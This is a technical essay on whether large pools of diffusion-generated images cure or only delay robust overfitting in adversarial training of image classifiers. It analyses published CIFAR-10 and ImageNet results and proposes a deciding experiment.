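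One answer is that the generator's design adds useful assumptions. In the example above, every entry of $\mu$ is the same. A generator that assumed this could average all 3,072 entries of a single image and find the right direction almost perfectly. Robust accuracy would rise from 2% to more than 99.9% with no further real data. Diffusion models also have built-in assumptions, such as how neighbouring pixels relate. It is unclear whether these explain the gains on CIFAR-10, since image classifiers share many of them.

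Generated images may also be easier to learn from than real ones. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022) studied the same two-class model but let the generated images follow a different distribution from the real ones. They found that robust accuracy improves when the generated classes are easier to tell apart, and designed a diffusion method that makes them more distinct. Gowal and colleagues' sufficient conditions, which assume unlimited network capacity, also do not require the generated images to match the real distribution exactly. However, the classes still have to differ in the right way, which the generator must learn from the same real images.

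The simplest explanation is that adversarial training wastes much of the information already in the training set. Without generated data, the WRN-28-10 was 9 points more robust at its best checkpoint than at its last, although the training set was the same throughout. A large supply of varied, realistic images can prevent that loss by stopping the network from memorizing, even if the images add no new information about the world.

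New information does help further, since real photographs raised robust accuracy more than diffusion images did in the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues.

### Permanent cure or delay?

The explanations make different predictions about a network that keeps training on the same large pool. These predictions are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Cause of the fall | Effect of a large, fixed pool |
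|---|---|
| Too few images | Permanent cure once the pool is large enough |
| Memorized hard images | Delay, unless the network is too small to memorize them |
| Wrong labels | Delay, possibly followed by a recovery |
| Lost shared features | Delay, if the training loss eventually becomes low |
| Lower learning rate | Depends on how long training continues at a low rate |

Dong and colleagues found evidence of a possible recovery when they trained a WRN-28-5, a narrower version of the usual network, at a fixed learning rate without generated data. Its robust test error rose as expected, then fell after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network overfitted without recovering, and a small one improved throughout. If this pattern holds more widely, whether overfitting occurs and whether it lasts depend on the size of the network as well as the amount of data.

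Generating new images throughout training would prevent the network from memorizing them, but it could still memorize the 50,000 real images, which repeat as long as they are part of each batch. If memorization is the main cause of robust overfitting, the network could eventually fit the hardest real images, and robust test accuracy would fall again. This could take very long if the network must use most of its capacity on the generated images.

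## Is robust overfitting removed or only postponed?

No published CIFAR-10 run with 500,000 or more diffusion images shows a late fall in robustness, but none of those runs repeated the generated images often enough to rule one out. With smaller pools, robustness did fall, starting after the network had trained on each generated image about 60 to 120 times. With the larger pools, no ordinary adversarial training run seems to have used each generated image more than 28 times.

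### Three separate claims

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that generated data "eliminates" robust overfitting, and later that it "effectively mitigates" it. The stronger word could mean any of three things:

- Robust test accuracy does not fall in the runs that researchers have tried.
- The robust generalization gap between training and test images closes.
- Robust test accuracy would never fall, however long training continued.

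The claim about existing runs is well supported for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The best and last checkpoints performed practically equally with every pool of 500,000 or more generated images. With 20 million images, this held at every training length up to 2,400 epochs.

Other remedies for overfitting add little or nothing once generated images are used, as would be expected if little overfitting is left. Wang and colleagues tried five stronger kinds of augmentation with 1 million generated images. One was IDBH, a scheme designed for adversarial training that beats the other four when there is no extra data. All five reached between 62.8% and 63.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35% for ordinary shifts and flips. Huang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for IKL, a modified form of the divergence in the TRADES loss. IKL added 1.9 points without generated data and 0.4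 points with 20 million generated images, though on slightly different networks.

In ordinary adversarial training, generated data narrows the generalization gap but does not close it, and adding more than 500,000 images narrows it no further. In the certified networks that Altstidl and colleagues trained, the gap mostly disappeared with 1 million, 5 million or 10 million added images. Even without generated data, though, those networks had shown almost no fall in robust test accuracy late in training, so a large gap does not always lead to a fall.

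The gap is also hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues plot a single training accuracy for each run. If that figure covers the mixed batches, readers could miss memorization of the real images. For example, if 30% of the images are real and a network classifies all of them correctly under attack, but only 65% of the generated ones, its overall training accuracy is 75.5%. That figure alone would not reveal that the network fits every real image.

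No finite experiment can prove that robustness would never fall. The best available evidence is how the timing of peak robustness changes as the pool of generated data grows.

### The peak comes later with a larger pool

The next table converts the best epochs from the pool-size experiment into views per image. The last column averages over all real and generated images in the run. These values are calculated from the published settings, and none of the papers reports them.

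| Generated pool | Best epoch | Views per real image | Views per generated image | Views per image, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 91 | – | 91 |
| 50K | 171 | 51 | 120 | 86 |
| 100K | 274 | 82 | 96 | 91 |
| 200K | 365 | 110 | 64 | 73 |

The best epoch quadruples from the first row to the last, but in every row robustness peaks after the network has seen the average image 73 to 91 times. We would expect this if generated images only delayed the fall in robustness, since a larger training set takes longer to memorize.

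The size of the decline after the peak also fits this explanation. After its peak, the 50,000-image run used each generated image another 160 times, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 6.9 points. The 100,000-image run used each image another 44 times and lost 5.4 points. The 200,000-image run used each image only six more times and lost 0.8 points. If this explanation is right, the 200,000-image run shows little robust overfitting only because it ended just after its peak.

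### How long the fall could take to return

Suppose the fall begins at about 100 views per generated image, whatever the size of the pool. The number of epochs needed to reach that point is

$$E = \frac{100\,N}{(1-\alpha)\times 50{,}000}$$

for a pool of $N$ images and an original-to-generated ratio of $\alpha$. The table uses a ratio of 0.3 for pools of up to 1 million images and 0.2 for larger ones. It compares the result with the longest known adversarial training run on a pool of each size.

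| Generated pool | Epochs to reach 100 views | Longest known run | Views per generated image in that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200K | 570 | 400 | 70 |
| 500K | 1,400 | 400 | 28 |
| 1M | 2,900 | 800 | 28 |
| 5M | 12,500 | 1,600 | 13 |
| 20M | 50,000 | 2,400 | 4.8 |
| 50M | 125,000 | 10,000 | 8 |

If this estimate is even roughly right, the 2,400-epoch run with 20 million images covered only about 5% of the training needed before the fall would begin. Counting views over all images instead, with a threshold of 90, gives somewhat shorter times: about 1,000 epochs for 500,000 images, 1,900 for 1 million and 36,000 for 20 million. No run has lasted that long either.

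The runs that Huang and colleagues listed in 2026 do not change this. Their own longest run on a pool of 1 million images lasted 400 epochs and used each generated image 14 times. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer for 10,000 epochs and used each real image 2,000 times, but their pool was so large that each generated image was used only about 8 times.

Altstidl and colleagues trained SortNet, a certified network, for 6,000 epochs with 5 million generated images, which is up to 60 views per image if each epoch contains 50,000 images. Certified accuracy was at most 0.2 points lower than after 3,000 epochs. But SortNet barely overfits without generated data, so it is a poor test of whether generated data prevents overfitting.

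### Weaknesses of the estimate

This extrapolation to pools of images a hundred times larger rests on four runs with pools of at most 200,000 images. Wang and colleagues did each run only once and located the peak with 1,024 held-out images, too few to place it precisely.

The learning rate is a bigger problem because all four runs followed a schedule that ended at epoch 400, so their peaks came at very different learning rates. On a plain cosine schedule, the rate was at 88% of its starting value at the peak of the run without generated data, 61% with 50,000 generated images, 23% with 100,000 and 2% with 200,000. Robust accuracy tends to rise as the rate approaches zero, which could delay the peak, but a low rate may also speed up memorization, which could make it come earlier. The 64 views for the 200,000-image pool could therefore be too high or too low, and a longer schedule might have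 put that peak well past epoch 400.

The number of views per generated image at the peak might also depend on the size of the pool. It fell from 120 to 96 to 64 as the pool grew, and if that trend continued, the decline would begin much sooner than the table suggests. Each doubling of the pool delayed the peak by only about 100 epochs, and at that rate a pool of 20 million images would peak at around epoch 1,000. However, four runs on that pool lasted 1,200 to 2,400 epochs with no measurable decline, which is evidence against this extrapolation.

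A threshold of 100 views could also be too low, or might not exist for large pools. The WRN-28-10 can fit 50,000 attacked images almost perfectly, but nobody has shown that it can fit a million that well. If the network is too small to memorize the pool, more repetition need not lead to overfitting. Dong and colleagues saw something similar without generated data, when their smallest network kept improving throughout a long run.

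### Evidence for a lasting cure

The strongest evidence that generated data does more than delay robust overfitting is how many times a model can train on the same real images without losing robustness. Without generated data, robustness began to fall after the model had seen each real image about 90 times, but with 20 million generated images it held steady even after 480. Repeating the real images is therefore not enough to cause robust overfitting when they make up only a fifth of each batch.

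Wu and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues both trained their most robust networks on each real image more than 1,000 times. The high accuracies of these networks make a large decline late in training unlikely for them too.

This evidence makes it less likely that the hardest real images alone could cause robust overfitting to return, since it would probably have started by now. The evidence does not show what would happen if the network also saw each *generated* image hundreds of times. The only runs that went past 100 views per generated image used pools of 50,000 and 100,000 images, and both overfitted.

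The flat curve in the longest runs is equally ambiguous. Robust accuracy rose by only 0.2 points between 1,600 and 2,400 epochs, which could be the start of a permanent plateau or a very broad peak before a decline. Training accuracy might distinguish the two, since a network that is slowly memorizing its training images should keep improving on them, but Wang and colleagues do not report it for these runs.

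Another reason for caution about flat test curves is that some generated images may closely resemble the test images. *Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigates whether this resemblance inflates the robustness scores of networks trained on large generated sets. Memorizing a generated image could help a network classify a similar test image, so robust test accuracy might hold steady even while the network got worse on less familiar photographs. The generator never saw the test set, so any resemblance would have to come through the training photographs or by chance. Testing on newly collected photographs would show whether the resemblance matters.

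### A stream of new images

If the generator supplied new images throughout training, the number of times an image can be safely repeated would matter only for the real data.

The real images would still repeat, but they can be left out with little loss of robustness. Wu and colleagues compared different mixes of real and generated images by training a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs with a pool of 50 million images. Robust accuracy under PGD-40 was 73.6% with generated images alone, 73.8% with 10% real images and 56.9% with real images alone. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a very robust network without real images.

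Occasional repeated images also seem harmless. When Bartoldson and colleagues restarted some of their training jobs, the data was put in a new random order, so the network saw certain images twice. They found no notable difference from a run that avoided such repeats.

The main obstacle is computing time. A 2,400-epoch run with 80% generated images needs 96 million of them. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, generating them would take about 210 hours on four A100 GPUs, compared with 138 hours for the training itself. Using 10 noise-removal steps instead of 20 would halve the generation time, but in their experiments it lowered robust accuracy by about half a point.

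With unlimited new images, the generator sets the limit on robustness. The network can still become too specialized in the generator's version of each class, as happened with BigGAN. In the inequality that Kua and Song use, error on real photographs is at most the error on generated images plus the distance between the two distributions. Longer training lowers the error on generated images but does not change the distance. Error on real photographs could still rise while staying below this bound, so new images do not guarantee that robust test accuracy will never fall.

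It is less clear how much further a better generator would help. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality may not be the main reason generated data works. They measured how many independent directions in a network's internal features were needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A network trained with generated data needed 11 and one trained without it needed 14, which suggests that generated images lead to simpler features. They say this may be because diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. If so, a generator whose images were as hard to classify as real photographs might lose part of the benefit. This is one small comparison, though, and the experiments on noise-removal steps show that very poor images limit robustness.

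### The ImageNet result

The clearest report of overfitting despite generated data is from experiments on ImageNet. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) increased both the amount of generated data and the size of the network, and observed "loss oscillation, leading to adversarial overfitting". They proposed ways to reduce it, and their method reached 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

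The oscillating loss may be a different problem from the one Rice and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, where the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. It could have at least two other causes.

One is a step size that is large for the curvature of the loss. Take a loss of $\tfrac{h}{2}\theta^2$ with a single weight $\theta$ and curvature $h$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta h)\,\theta$$

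If the curvature $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With $\eta = 0.005$, this happens at curvatures above 400. In a real network the curvature changes during training, so the loss can oscillate when the curvature is near this limit without diverging. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) describes this behaviour on CIFAR-10. The loss under attack first fell almost steadily, then oscillated while continuing to fall over longer periods, so oscillation alone is not a sign of overfitting.

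The other candidate is catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness that can occur when training uses an attack that takes little compute. *Rethinking Fast Adversarial Training* (Zareapoor and Shamsolmoali, 2025) found that abrupt and irregular changes in the loss accompany it. Researchers often choose such attacks on ImageNet because its images are much larger, so this failure would be more likely there.

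Robust accuracy on both the training and test images would distinguish the three.

| Problem | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | keeps rising | falls |
| Catastrophic overfitting | collapses under a multi-step attack | collapses under a multi-step attack |
| Step size too large for the curvature | rises and falls, improving over time | rises and falls, often improving over time |

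The word "overfitting" suggests the first row, but the oscillation suggests the other two. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence that robust overfitting returns on CIFAR-10, and better evidence that generated data alone does not make adversarial training stable on a larger dataset.

Even if the problem was robust overfitting, the pool of generated images may have been too small for the dataset. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stopped falling when there were 4 to 10 times as many generated images as real ones. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so the same ratio would require 5 million to 13 million generated images. If the number per class matters instead, ImageNet would need 20 million to 50 million.

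Huang and colleagues used 4 million generated images on ImageNet, about three times the number of real images. Robust accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.3% with ConvNeXt-B and from 51.6% to 54.9% with ViT-B/16. Generated images can help on ImageNet at a lower ratio of generated to real images than the one that stopped the fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But both networks started from strong pretrained models, and the results do not include a comparison of the best and last checkpoints.

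### An experiment that could decide

The most informative test would train a WRN-28-10 well over 100 times on each image in a fixed pool of 500,000 to 1 million diffusion images. At a ratio of 0.3, a run of 3,000 epochs uses each image 210 times with the smaller pool and 105 times with the larger. The smaller pool is better because 210 is far beyond every estimate of when the fall should begin.

Such a run would take about 170 hours on four A100 GPUs, only a quarter longer than the 2,400-epoch run that Wang and colleagues have already done. Several details of the design matter:

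- Label smoothing should be off, and robust accuracy should come from the current weights as well as the average. Otherwise a flat curve might be due to smoothing or averaging.
- The learning rate should stay constant for most of the run. Short side runs could branch off every few hundred epochs and lower the rate to zero. This would show how robust the network would have been if training had ended at each point, without tying the peak to one schedule.
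- Robust accuracy on the training images should be measured separately for real and generated images.
- A second run should use the same settings with a new set of generated images every epoch. Both networks would then see the real images equally often and make the same number of updates, so any difference between them would come from repeating the generated images.

The separate training accuracies would also help to explain the result.

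| Real training images | Generated training images | Test images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| level | level | level | The network cannot memorize this much data, so the cure may last |
| rises | rises | falls | The pool only postponed robust overfitting |
| rises | level | falls | Memorizing the real images is enough to bring it back |
| rises | rises | level | Memorization continues but no longer does harm |

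If robust test accuracy fell in the run with the fixed pool but not in the run with new images, that would be the clearest sign that overfitting is only postponed. If it fell in neither run after 210 views, the idea of a threshold near 100 views would be wrong for pools of this size.

A version that needs less compute would repeat the 200,000-image run for 1,200 epochs, which would take about 70 hours. If robustness starts to fall once the network has seen each generated image 64 to 100 times, it should peak between epochs 365 and 570. By the end, the network would have seen each generated image 210 times, and robustness should have fallen by several points. If it fell by only 0.8 points, as in the original run, the case for postponement would be much weaker.
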